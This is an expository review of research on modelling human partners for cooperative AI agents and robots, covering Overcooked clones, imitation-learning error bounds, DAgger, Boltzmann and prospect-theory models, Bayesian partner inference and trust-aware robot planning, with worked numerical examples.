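The proof assumes that the model is accurate in every situation, but behavioural cloning reduces errors only in the situations that people recorded. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) weakens this assumption by proving a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulated world. Those situations can still be very different from the recorded ones.

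One reason is that a clone's mistakes can lead it into situations its demonstrator never met, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a clone with an error rate of ε in its demonstrator's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts by itself for T steps. With an error rate of 1% and a round of 400 steps, there would be about four mistakes if errors didn't compound. The formula gives an upper limit of 1,600, which is more than the number of steps, so for a round this long the limit is informative only if the error rate is below one in 400.

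When an agent trains with such a clone, the simulated kitchen can drift into situations that people wouldn't produce. The clones that kept walking into each other in the 2019 study had drifted this way. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits a simulator's forecast error into two parts. The *response error* occurs when the simulator gives the wrong result for the situation people are really in. The *state-displacement error* occurs because earlier errors have already put the simulation in a different situation, and its upper limit grows with every step. A clone may therefore predict the next action well but still predict poorly what the kitchen will look like a minute later.

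The recordings in Overcooked show people playing with people. A trained agent may take routes that people rarely take, or wait where nobody would wait, so its partner has to react to situations that the recordings don't contain. This difference between the situations in training and those in use is called *distribution shift*. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) measure it by comparing how often a policy takes a particular action in a particular situation with how often that combination appears in the data. If the agent spends 20% of its time on a combination that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 20. In their analysis, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest such ratios, and it has no limit if the agent does something that never appears in the data.

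The agent's training can make this worse by searching for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the recordings show that an ordinary plan is worth 5.5. Twenty unusual plans are each really worth 5, but the model has little data on them, so it predicts either 4 or 6 for each, with equal chance. The model's errors average out to zero, but the agent will almost certainly find at least one unusual plan with a predicted value of 6, choose it and earn 5 instead of 5.5. With only one unusual plan, this would happen half the time. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is to choose one that the model overrates.

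A model can make situations with little data look much better than they are and so attract the agent to them, which Ross and Bagnell expect to happen in practice. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit errors in a model trained to imitate people. Suppose people rarely met head-on in the recorded games, and the model happens to step aside whenever it meets someone head-on. The agent could learn to walk straight at its partner, which would work in training but fail with a person who stands still.

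### The planner that got stuck

Besides agents that learned by trial and error, Carroll and colleagues tested agents that planned by searching through possible sequences of moves during the game. The search took so much computing that the researchers could test the planning agents in only two of the five kitchens.

One planner had no human model. The researchers worked out in advance how two cooks could best move between any pair of positions. During the game, the planner searched over tasks such as "get an onion" and "serve the dish" for the best joint plan, looking three deliveries ahead. It took the first step of its part, saw what its partner had done and planned again, always assuming that the partner would follow the best joint plan from then on.

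The human-aware planner searched over its own moves and used a human model to predict what the partner would do in each situation. The researchers could not work out the routes in advance this time, because the partner's next move could depend on everything in the kitchen. To keep the search manageable, they made the partner deterministic, always taking the action its model gave the highest probability. They did this to both the clone used for planning and the proxy human used for testing.

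Two planners without a human model scored higher together than two self-play agents. When one of these planners was paired with the proxy human, its score dropped sharply. The researchers attribute much of the drop to the planner's assumption that its partner would move optimally, since the proxy was much slower. A planner that used the exact proxy as its model did far better. But a planner that used the clone as its model often got stuck in a loop with the proxy until the game ended, and scored little or nothing. It could do much worse than the planner with no human model.

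The clone was more like the proxy than like a real person, so it was not an especially bad predictor of the proxy. Its errors probably did so much harm because of the rule that each player always takes its most likely action. Suppose the planner and the proxy meet in a narrow passage. The clone gives a probability of 51% to stepping aside and 49% to staying put, while the proxy's probabilities are the other way round. The total variation distance between them is only 0.02. Under the rule, the clone always steps aside and the proxy always stays put, so the distance becomes 1. The planner expects the way to be clear, so it walks forward, bumps into the proxy and ends up where it started. Since the situation is the same, it makes the same plan again.

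If the proxy had chosen its actions at random with these probabilities, it would have stayed put six times in a row less than 2% of the time. A planner that used the exact proxy as its model would also have avoided the loop, because it would have predicted that the proxy would stay put.

The experiment shows that such loops can happen but is a poor guide to how common they are. The planners played for only 100 steps, and the researchers multiplied the scores by four to make them comparable with the other results, so each soup added 80 points instead of 20. With deterministic players, repeating a game from the same starting position produces the same game, so the results from the two kitchens probably rest on very few distinct games.

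### Why the same kind of clone helped the learning agent

The human-aware agent that learned by trial and error trained with a clone that still chose its actions at random. In the narrow passage, the clone would have stepped aside in some rounds and stayed put in others, so the agent would have had to learn to handle both. A small error in the clone's probabilities would change how often the agent practised each case, but wouldn't remove either from training.

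The learning agent also optimised less thoroughly than the planner. It had learned to cook through self-play before it was paired with the clone, and its training gave it a small reward for varying its actions. Both probably made it less dependent on any single prediction, though Carroll and colleagues did not test this. They could have trained an agent with a deterministic clone, or let the planner's partner act at random, to find out how much of the difference came from determinism.

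The planners provide some evidence that the human-aware agent did not do well only because a clone had exposed it to varied situations. Carroll and colleagues point out that a planner can work out what to do from any situation without having practised in it. The planner without a human model still did badly with the proxy, so a wrong expectation about the partner can hurt performance even when unfamiliar situations are not a problem. Carroll and colleagues also note that population-based training, which should produce more robust agents than self-play, had the same weakness, but this is weaker evidence because their population had only three agents.

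A model cloned from human behaviour may be good enough for one use but not for another. An agent that has practised with a range of partner behaviour can tolerate errors that would stop a planner relying only on the model's top prediction.

### Can new recordings repair the model?

Carroll and colleagues propose recording people as they play with the current agent and retraining the human model on those games, which would contain the situations that the agent creates. They would then train a new agent and repeat the process as needed. The researchers already had such recordings from their study with 60 people, but they report using them only to test how well each model predicted the players.

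The idea comes from *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), an imitation learning method developed by Ross and colleagues. A learner first imitates an expert's recorded actions. It then acts by itself, and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the process repeats. Collecting data with a human partner is easier in one respect, since people show how they respond to the agent just by playing with it.

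With DAgger, an imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by roughly uTε at most. Here T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert.

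Ross and Bagnell adapted the method to models used for planning, which is closer to how an agent would use a model of human behaviour. In their version, half of each new batch of data comes from running the current agent and half from a fixed source, such as an expert. The possible loss then no longer depends on how far the agent strays from the original data.

They tested this on a simulated helicopter, using three sources of starting data. In each of two hovering tests, a model fitted once to a fixed source worked well with only one of the three, while the repeated method worked with all of them. An older method that used the expert's data only in the first round improved and then levelled off. Designers who apply the idea to human partners should therefore keep adding recordings of ordinary human play and not rely only on games with the latest agent.

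Collecting data in repeated rounds is harder with people than with a helicopter. The hovering tests took 50 or 100 rounds, and each round with people would need new games and probably new participants. People may also change how they play as they get used to an agent, whereas the helicopter's physics stayed the same. The guarantee applies to the best agent from all the rounds, or to a random choice among them, but not necessarily to the newest agent, which may be worse than an earlier one if its strategy has again moved into unfamiliar situations.

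The best evidence with people comes from *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024). In its game, a person and an AI agent move around a grid of 64 squares, and each can reach one star and one triangle. They earn points if both reach the same shape without colliding. The researchers told 190 people which shape to aim for, recorded their moves, and trained a model to imitate most of these players. The model correctly predicted 79% of the moves of players left out of its training, compared with 45% when the researchers assumed that people take the shortest path.

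The clone stayed fairly accurate when the agent changed. When the researchers trained clones on games with one kind of agent and tested them on games with others, average accuracy stayed between 75% and 79%. They then tested five new agents with 400 other people, who chose their own goals. The clone's accuracy was 61% when it guessed the goal at random and 73% when the researchers added a method for inferring it. The drop from 79% therefore reflects the unknown goals as well as the new agents.

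An agent trained on the clone scored significantly higher with people than a self-play agent did (p < .0001). Its score did not differ significantly from that of an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play with eight partners. So recordings of people playing with AI agents can produce a useful human model, but the researchers did not compare it with a model built from games between people. They also did not test whether retraining the clone on the games with the new agents would help.

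In simulations, agents lost reward when they were trained for the wrong partner. When the partner was the clone, a model of human behaviour, the agent trained on it earned an average reward of 0.63, compared with 0.49 for the self-play agent. When the partner was a self-play agent, which played optimally, the agent trained on the clone earned 0.53, compared with 0.62 for the self-play agent.

Retraining also can't fix a model that has no way to represent what people do. Ross and Bagnell say that their method either finds a good policy or reveals that no model of the chosen kind fits the collected data. For example, a clone that sees only the current situation can't represent someone who acts on what happened earlier. In the grid game, adding both players' past actions improved predictions. In Overcooked, adding past actions made Niemantsverdriet's clones perform worse with AI partners, which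 were absent from the recordings. The games and measures differ, but these results suggest that a model may need both a memory of past actions and recordings of people with AI partners.

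## Which assumptions about human behaviour hold up best?

Recordings of people are slow and expensive to collect, so a designer who has only a few must fill the gaps with assumptions about how people choose. The simplest assumption is that people always take the best action, which worked badly for self-play agents in the kitchen. Most alternatives still assume that people pursue a goal the designer can describe, but add an account of how they fall short of it. No account has performed best in every test. The most popular one predicted people poorly in several studies but did about as well as a more refined one in another.

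### Noisy rationality

The popular account is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. A person may choose any action, but the probability of an action rises with its value:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σₓ exp(βQ(x))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, the sum runs over all available actions x, and β is the *rationality coefficient*, which is zero or more. Suppose one action is worth 2 and another 1. With β = 0, the person picks at random. With β = 1, the person chooses the better action 73% of the time, and with β = 3, 95% of the time. If the designer already knows the values, only β has to be estimated from data, so a few recordings may be enough. The formula matches the one for human-regularised search when β = 1/λ and the clone gives every action the same probability.

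The errors in this model are unsystematic. A person may sometimes take the worse of two actions, but the model can never make that action the more likely one. If 80% of people choose the worse action, the model can predict at most 50%, at β = 0. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary between situations, so that people can be more error-prone in some than in others. But as long as β isn't negative, the better action is still at least as likely as the worse one in every situation.

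### People who avoid risk

Gambles expose this weakness. Offered $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, took a model of such choices from behavioural economics, *cumulative prospect theory*. It keeps the formula for noisy rationality but first converts rewards and probabilities into the ones people seem to act on. A reward x counts as

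v(x) = xᵐ for gains, and −k(−x)ⁿ for losses

When m and n are below 1, the difference between 100 and 110 counts for less than the difference between 10 and 20. When k is above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains. A probability p counts as

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

When c is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The value of c can differ between gains and losses.

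A robot car waiting to turn left across traffic needs to predict whether an oncoming driver will stop at a yellow light. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine approaching the light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, but stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. In one version, the light turned red 95% of the time, so stopping was the better choice. In the other, it turned red 5% of the time, so accelerating was better on average. Most people stopped in both versions, with or without an eight-second time limit. They chose the better option 93% of the time when the expected rewards were far apart, so they weren't simply careless.

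The researchers compared each model's predicted choices with people's actual choices using the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which lower is better. The risk-aware model scored −5.7 and the noisy-rationality model scored −3.3. The whole advantage came from the version with a 5% risk. In the other version, where people mostly chose optimally, the models did not differ significantly (p = .67).

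Kwon and colleagues apparently scored the models on the same answers they had used to fit them. This favours the risk-aware model, which has six adjustable numbers to noisy rationality's one, so we can't tell from the scores how well either model would predict new people. But noisy rationality would have fit poorly even with more data, because it cannot represent a majority that prefers the worse option.

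The second task tested whether a better prediction helps a robot. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. The stable tower always earned 20 points. The unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average, one point more. Most of the 50 people in an online survey chose the stable tower.

Prospect theory does not predict this caution by itself. With m = 0.8 and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower is valued at 11.0 and the unstable one at 8.3. Setting c = 0.6 makes the 20% chance of success count as 26%, which raises the unstable tower's value to 10.8. People's reduced sensitivity to large rewards favours the stable tower, but their tendency to overweight small chances favours the unstable one, so the designer needs data to find out which effect is stronger.

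Ten people then worked with the real robot. After ten practice trials, they built one tower with the robot using the risk-aware model and one with it using noisy rationality. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. Under noisy rationality, the robot predicted the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and then had to plan again. With the risk-aware model, teams finished sooner (p < .05) and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. The paper also reports p < .05 for distance, but t(9) = 2.24 narrowly misses that threshold in a two-sided test.

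This is direct evidence that a more realistic assumption can help a team, though it comes from ten people and a choice between two towers. A robot that had counted which tower people built in practice might have done as well. The model should do better than counting in new situations, but there the robot must know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. Kwon and colleagues tested people only on single decisions, although they also report more accurate predictions for sequences of moves in a small grid world.

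### Errors that repeat

Noisy rationality also treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, although real people have habits. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) imagine someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, even though route B is shorter. If the designer has fixed the rewards in advance, noisy rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day, because earlier choices don't affect its predictions.

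Their model applies the same formula to whole policies instead of single actions or routes:

P(μ) ∝ exp(βJ(μ))

where J(μ) is the total reward the person can expect from following policy μ. Each person has one policy and keeps to it, so everything they do is evidence of what they will do next.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 27% of people usually take route A, the rest usually take route B, and everyone follows their habit on 90% of days. A stranger then has a 32% chance of taking route A. After the stranger takes it once, the chance for the next day rises to 72%, and after four days in a row on route A it is 90%. In a model without habits, the chance would stay at 32%.

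The kitchen game has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to produce them. As in GAMMA, a list of random numbers sets the style of play. But this network learned its styles without human data, from the game's reward and a bonus for variety. The researchers then used it to generate thousands of rounds, and trained a second network on them to predict a player's next action from the round so far.

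Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on 2019 recordings of people playing in three of the five Overcooked kitchens. Their model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate other people's games, although it could learn about the player only from the current round, which lasted less than three minutes. Noisy rationality and self-play did no better than random guessing. Part of the model's advantage over them may have come from learning how often a player stands still, since the test used cross-entropy loss. But Laidlaw and Dragan also give examples that leave out "stay put", in which the model learned to predict a player's repeated mistake while noisy rationality kept predicting the better move.

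The benefit for teamwork is less clear. When paired with a proxy human, an agent trained on the new model did better than one trained on noisy rationality in all three kitchens and came close to the human-aware agent. Giving the agent a memory of its partner's actions made little difference. An agent without memory can't learn a particular partner's habits during a round, so its gain must have come from something else, perhaps practice with varied and fairly competent partners. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that memory made little difference because agents with memory are harder to train. They did not test any of the agents with people.

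The model also depends on the designer knowing what people want. It gives little probability to a cook who insists on slow tomato soup, unless the designer anticipated that preference.

### Is the person trying to teach the robot?

Some choices that look like mistakes are deliberate. A person who knows that a robot is watching may take a roundabout path to show it something. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes *literal* people, who simply pursue the task, from *pedagogic* people, who choose actions that teach the robot about the task. It calls a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person the robot assumes it is working with.

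In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed, whereas if it assumes the person is pedagogic, it is certain that grass is forbidden.

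Suppose also that crossing the grass earns 3 if it is allowed and costs 1 if it is not (the payoffs are invented). Even after seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot expects to gain 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 by crossing, so it always crosses. The pedagogic robot crosses only after seeing someone on the grass. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1 | 1 |
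| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings have the same order in every common-payoff game, though some may tie. Let R₀ and H₀ be the literal robot and person, and R₁ and H₁ the pedagogic ones. Then

V(R₁, H₁) ≥ V(R₀, H₁) ≥ V(R₀, H₀) ≥ V(R₁, H₀)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with a pedagogic person. The second holds because pedagogic people adjust their behaviour to help a literal robot, and the theorem assumes that the adjustment does no harm. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

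It is therefore worse for a robot to assume wrongly that a person is teaching it than to assume wrongly that they are not. A person who is teaching has already adapted to a literal robot, which doesn't expect to be taught. But when a pedagogic robot, which does expect it, works with a literal person, neither has adapted to the other, and the robot reads meaning into choices that weren't meant to teach it anything.

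The literal robot has the better worst case, but it isn't always the better choice. In the example, the pedagogic robot earns more on average if over a third of people are teaching. The proof also assumes that the robot responds perfectly to its model of people, and that people's attempts to teach work at least as well as their ordinary behaviour would.

Milli and Dragan checked the theorem against data that other researchers had collected from 60 people. Each person crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned money only for their own points, while the other also earned money for the points of a learner who would study their route. The robots had to infer the rules from the routes.

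As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate when people were literal than the literal robot was when people were teaching. When people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not significant. It did better than the literal robot, as expected, with simulated teachers who followed the model of teaching exactly, so the model was evidently too far from how people teach.

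One reason is that people differed. The literal model better described 89.7% of the first group, while the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the second. In a simulation with that mix of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's, so other errors must have contributed too. A blend of both models predicted people's routes much better, but giving it to the pedagogic robot did not improve the robot's guesses.

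An example adapted from the paper shows how a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can lead a robot to worse guesses about what they want. Of nine guests, three want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers point at the kettle and one waits, while four of the coffee drinkers take out a filter and two wait. In model A, coffee drinkers wait a third of the time, which is correct. In model B, they wait two-thirds of the time. Both models are right about the tea drinkers. Suppose a robot assumes tea and coffee are equally popular and sees a guest waiting. With model A, it puts the chance that the guest wants coffee at one half. With model B, it puts the chance at two-thirds, which is correct, because the model's error happens to cancel out the robot's mistaken assumption about coffee's popularity.

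### Structured models and learned models

The designer chose the structure of all these models, and data only set a few numbers within it. A clone has much less structure. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated driving task in the first version of *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019; HRI is human–robot interaction).

The structured model assumed that a driver weighs a few concerns, such as making progress, staying in lane and keeping clear of other cars, and knows what the robot car plans to do. The robot learned only how much the driver cared about each concern. The alternative was a neural network that learned to predict the driver's movements directly. The driver was simulated, so the researchers could control how wrong the structured model's assumptions were.

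The network needed roughly a hundred times as much data to approach the structured model's results when the assumptions were correct. It overtook the structured model when they were wrong enough, after about 500 samples with a driver who planned one step ahead instead of five, and after 900 with a driver who judged the distance to other cars differently. The structured model did far worse with a driver who panicked and stopped when a car came up close behind.

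Swamy, Schulz and colleagues later revised the paper and replaced the task. In the original task, the robot approached a driver from behind and tried to get the driver to move aside, but the researchers realised that most wrong predictions would still have led to the right plan. In the new task, trucks block two of three lanes, and the robot should merge in front of a driver in the third, which works only if the driver makes room.

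Both models began with data from a person driving alone. The structured model already assumed that drivers want to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down, and the robot merged ahead. The network's data contained no examples of a driver reacting to another car, so the robot waited and merged behind. Recording more drives with this robot did not help, because it never tried to cut in and the new data therefore never showed a driver making room. The network caught up only when trained on drives in which the robot already behaved optimally, and it still needed about ten times as much data as the structured model.

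A model cloned from human behaviour can make errors in situations its data doesn't cover. Repeated recording is meant to correct these errors, but it can fail if the agent is too cautious to create the situations it needs to learn about. Recordings of skilled drivers merging in front of one another might fill this gap.

In the new task, the network never outperformed the structured model, even when the structured model's assumptions were wrong. But this was partly luck. The structured model wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver who tried to stay in front would slow down. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, too few to include the later benefits of merging, and the wrong prediction made up for this by making merging seem worthwhile. On a real road, counting on an aggressive driver to brake could cause a crash. Swamy and colleagues expect that in most tasks a network with enough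 of the right data would eventually do better than the structured model.

The two versions gave more similar results on transfer. When the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them with altered ones, the structured model generally did better. In the revised task, though, some altered drivers were slower, which made merging easier and helped the structured model for a reason unrelated to its accuracy.

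### Starting from good play

Swamy and colleagues hoped for methods that would rely on assumptions while data are scarce and on data once there is enough. *Optimal Behavior Prior*, which Yang and colleagues used to improve their Overcooked clone, works this way. A *prior* is an assumption built into a model before it is trained on any data. Starting the clone from random weights amounts to assuming that people act at random, so the clone has to learn from the recordings both how to cook and how people differ from good cooks. If it starts from a self-play agent's weights instead, it only has to learn the differences.

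Unlike the structured driving model, this prior doesn't limit what the clone can eventually learn. In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues trained only the last layer of the self-play network on the recordings, and the result was slightly better than when they retrained the whole network. This suggests that the self-play agent had already learned most of what the clone needed to know about kitchens, and that the clone mainly had to learn how the person chooses actions.

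However, the "person" was a simulated player, and Yang and colleagues note that people's strategies in this game differ little from those of self-play agents, except in speed. In Hanabi, the same starting point would probably include a private hint code, and training on the recordings would have to remove that code before teaching anything else.

Assumptions about human behaviour can also come from research on human physiology. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) uses such research to give artificial partners reaction delays and perceptual limits. In a modified version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, these partners played more like people than unconstrained agents did. Agents trained with them matched the best rivals in cross-play. Simmons and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.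 The approach needs no recordings of play and no theory of what people want, but reaction times alone aren't enough to predict which way round a loop a person will go.

### Realistic partners and useful partners

Most of these studies judge a human model by how closely it matches people. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether that is a good way to choose a training partner for a robot. They built rule-based and learned models of people driving on a motorway and handing over an object. The driving models came from recordings of traffic in Germany, and the handover models from 13 pairs of people. They scored each model on common measures of realism and variety, then used it to train robots by reinforcement learning.

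The scores did not consistently predict how well the robots performed. The ranking of the models also changed with how the researchers represented people's movements, for example when they used features learned by a neural network. As in the other driving studies, the tests used simulated people.

Jiang and colleagues also found that a robot tested with one human model sometimes did better if it had trained with a different model than if it had trained with the same one. This can't happen if training finds the best response, but reinforcement learning only approximates it. A less realistic partner may make the task easier to learn, or may more often create the situations in which the robot has most to learn. A designer choosing between assumptions should therefore train an agent on each and compare their performance.

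## What happens when people differ, and change as they play?

A single human model describes one player, whatever its designer assumes about how people choose, but an agent will meet many players. Some will do the same task in opposite ways, and some will change how they play after seeing how the agent behaves.

### The partner nobody has met

Suppose half of all people always keep left when they meet someone in a corridor, and the other half always keep right. A clone of these people without memory goes left or right at random each time, like the clone that mixed players who went round the loop in opposite directions. Over three meetings, a real person always keeps to the same side, while the clone does so only a quarter of the time.

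More recordings won't help, because a model without memory can't do better than predicting 50%. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.69 at every meeting. A model that stored the person's first choice would have the same loss at the first meeting and zero loss afterwards.

An agent that trains with this clone gains nothing by remembering which side its partner chose. Say the two meet ten times in a round and collide whenever one keeps left and the other keeps right. The agent will collide with the clone five times on average whatever it does. If it settles on the left, it will later collide ten times with half of the people it meets and never with the rest. An agent that copied its partner's last choice would collide at most once with each person.

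The problem is milder when the situation shows what a person has chosen. Someone halfway round a loop and facing clockwise will probably carry on clockwise, and the clones that Carroll and colleagues built received the direction each player faced as input. Dithering is more likely where the routes meet again, such as at a dispenser that every cook returns to.

GAMMA addresses the problem by using simulated partners that each keep one style for a whole round, but the agent still has to work out which style its human partner has.

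### Guessing the partner's type

Carroll and colleagues suggested a way to do this but did not test it. A designer would train several human models on different people in the recordings. During a game, the agent would plan with whichever model best fits its partner's moves so far.

The standard tool for the first step is Bayes' rule:

P(type | moves) ∝ P(type) × P(first move | type) × P(second move | type) × …

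Suppose there are two equally common types of cook. Type A goes clockwise round the loop with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.2. After one clockwise move, the probability of type A is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. After two, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.04), or about 95%. The agent can stop planning for both types within a couple of moves, which helps in a round that lasts only a minute or so.

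Now suppose the partner is neither type and goes clockwise exactly half the time. Each clockwise move multiplies the odds in favour of type A by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each anticlockwise move divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. After ten moves in each direction, the odds are (4.5/8)¹⁰, or about 0.003. The agent is now 99.7% sure that its partner is type B, so it expects a clockwise move about one time in five, although the person still goes clockwise half the time.

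The calculation goes wrong because it compares the types only with each other. Type B explains the twenty moves badly, but type A explains them even worse, so B gets the higher probability. More evidence makes the agent more certain but no more accurate. A coin-toss model would have given the same moves 87 times the probability that type B did. If the designer had included it as a third type with a prior probability of 1%, it would now have a probability of about 64%.

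People who change their minds cause a related problem. If a cook goes clockwise twenty times and then switches direction for good, the agent needs 15 anticlockwise moves before it considers type B more likely. An agent can react faster by giving less weight to old observations, but it then takes longer to become sure of a partner who never changes.

### Keeping track of the model's own accuracy

A robot can guard against both problems by checking how well its model has been predicting and acting more carefully when the predictions fail. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small drone that shares a room with someone walking. The drone flies at up to 0.25 metres a second in each direction and the person walks at about 1 metre a second, so the drone can't wait until the last moment to get out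 of the way.

The drone predicts the person's path with the noisy-rationality formula, in which a lower β means more random choices. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how far the robot can currently rely on its model, whereas designers usually treat it as a fact about the person. Someone who swerves round a puddle that the robot can't see is behaving sensibly, but a low β is still appropriate because the model's predictions are failing.

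The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule at every step. Between steps it evens out the probabilities slightly, so old observations gradually count for less. Like the coin-toss model in the kitchen example, a low β is always available when nothing else fits.

In an invented example, a walker can head straight for her goal or swerve to either side, and swerving is worth 1 less to her. The model gives each swerve a probability of about 0.00005 with β = 10 and about 0.33 with β = 0.05. A robot that starts out considering these two values equally likely is more than 99% sure of the higher one after five straight steps. A single swerve then makes it 97% sure of the lower one. The robot can lose confidence faster than it gains it, which is sensible when misplaced confidence could cause a collision.

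When β is low, the predicted positions of the person spread out over the room. The planner rejects any point on a route where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, so the drone takes a wider path. The drone can also estimate the person's goal and β together. It then flies efficiently while she walks towards a goal in its model, and more cautiously when she heads somewhere else.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared their adaptive drone with two whose β was fixed at 10 or 0.05. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than the other two and also arrived sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, the three drones kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive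 one was several seconds faster.

The drone that always treated its model as unreliable also came closer to people near the spill than the adaptive drone did. So giving a robot permanently low confidence in its model isn't enough. The method is useful because it distinguishes times when the model works from times when it doesn't.

The 1% limit also applies only to the riskiest single moment of a planned flight, so the risk over the whole flight can be higher. The researchers acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on the drone's constant replanning to make up for it. The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that people never do. That is a cautious assumption for a drone, which can keep its distance. But a cook in a shared kitchen will deliver few soups if it backs away whenever its partner does something odd, and the partner will certainly react to it.

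### People adapt to the agent

In the 2019 Overcooked study, participants learned to keep out of the way of an agent that didn't give way to them. A fixed human model can't represent this learning, so the policy that works best with the model may not be the best one with people.

In an invented example, an agent and a person meet 20 times in a narrow passage. A collision delays the team by three steps, a detour by the agent by two, and a detour by the person by one. The person starts by walking straight ahead but learns to step aside after two collisions. An agent with a fixed model of the person predicts that walking straight ahead would cause 20 collisions and lose 60 steps, so it steps aside every time and the team loses 40. If the agent had walked straight ahead every time, the team would have lost only 24 steps, six from the two collisions and 18 from the person's detours. To find this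 better policy, the agent needs a model of how people learn. Carroll and colleagues suggest either a network with a memory or an explicit theory of human learning.

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) followed this kind of adaptation over a longer period. In their version of the Cramped Room kitchen, 23 people each played 20 rounds with the same self-play agent, whose policy never changed. The people took over more and more of the deliveries, but the number of soups per round did not change significantly. In a separate group of 18 pairs of people, scores rose steadily.

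McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent could do most of the work alone, so its skill hid whatever the people were learning. People may also have moved towards the job they found more satisfying, or the one the agent did worst. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers present it as a demonstration of their software, and with 23 people a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. But the study does show that who does what can change while the score stays stable. A clone trained on the first few rounds would have mispredicted the later ones.

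### Gaining trust, and losing it on purpose

If people respond to what an agent does, the agent can choose its actions partly to influence their response. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot arm that chooses its actions partly for their effect on a person's trust in it. The arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The first three columns of numbers show the points the team receives, and the last shows the chance of success above which letting the robot try is worth more than stepping in.

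| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Worth letting it try if success is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | At all possible |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | More than 67% likely |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | More than 75% likely |

People who doubt the robot will therefore probably still let it take the bottles, and can then see that it works. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it treats trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7 and estimates it from whether the person steps in. A model fitted to data from 222 online participants predicts how trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, and how likely the person is to step in at each level of trust.

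With this model, the robot cleared the bottles first and the glass last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and began with the glass, the most valuable object. Both robots always succeeded. Participants stepped in when the robot went for the glass less often with the trust-aware robot, by 31% in an online test with 201 people and by 71% in a test with a real arm and 20 people. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored significantly higher in both tests (p = .006 and p = .004).

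The robot may not have needed a model of trust to achieve this. The researchers did not test a robot that simply follows the rule "safest object first", which would have taken the objects in much the same order. The model with trust also fitted the original data only slightly better than one without it, even though it had more adjustable numbers.

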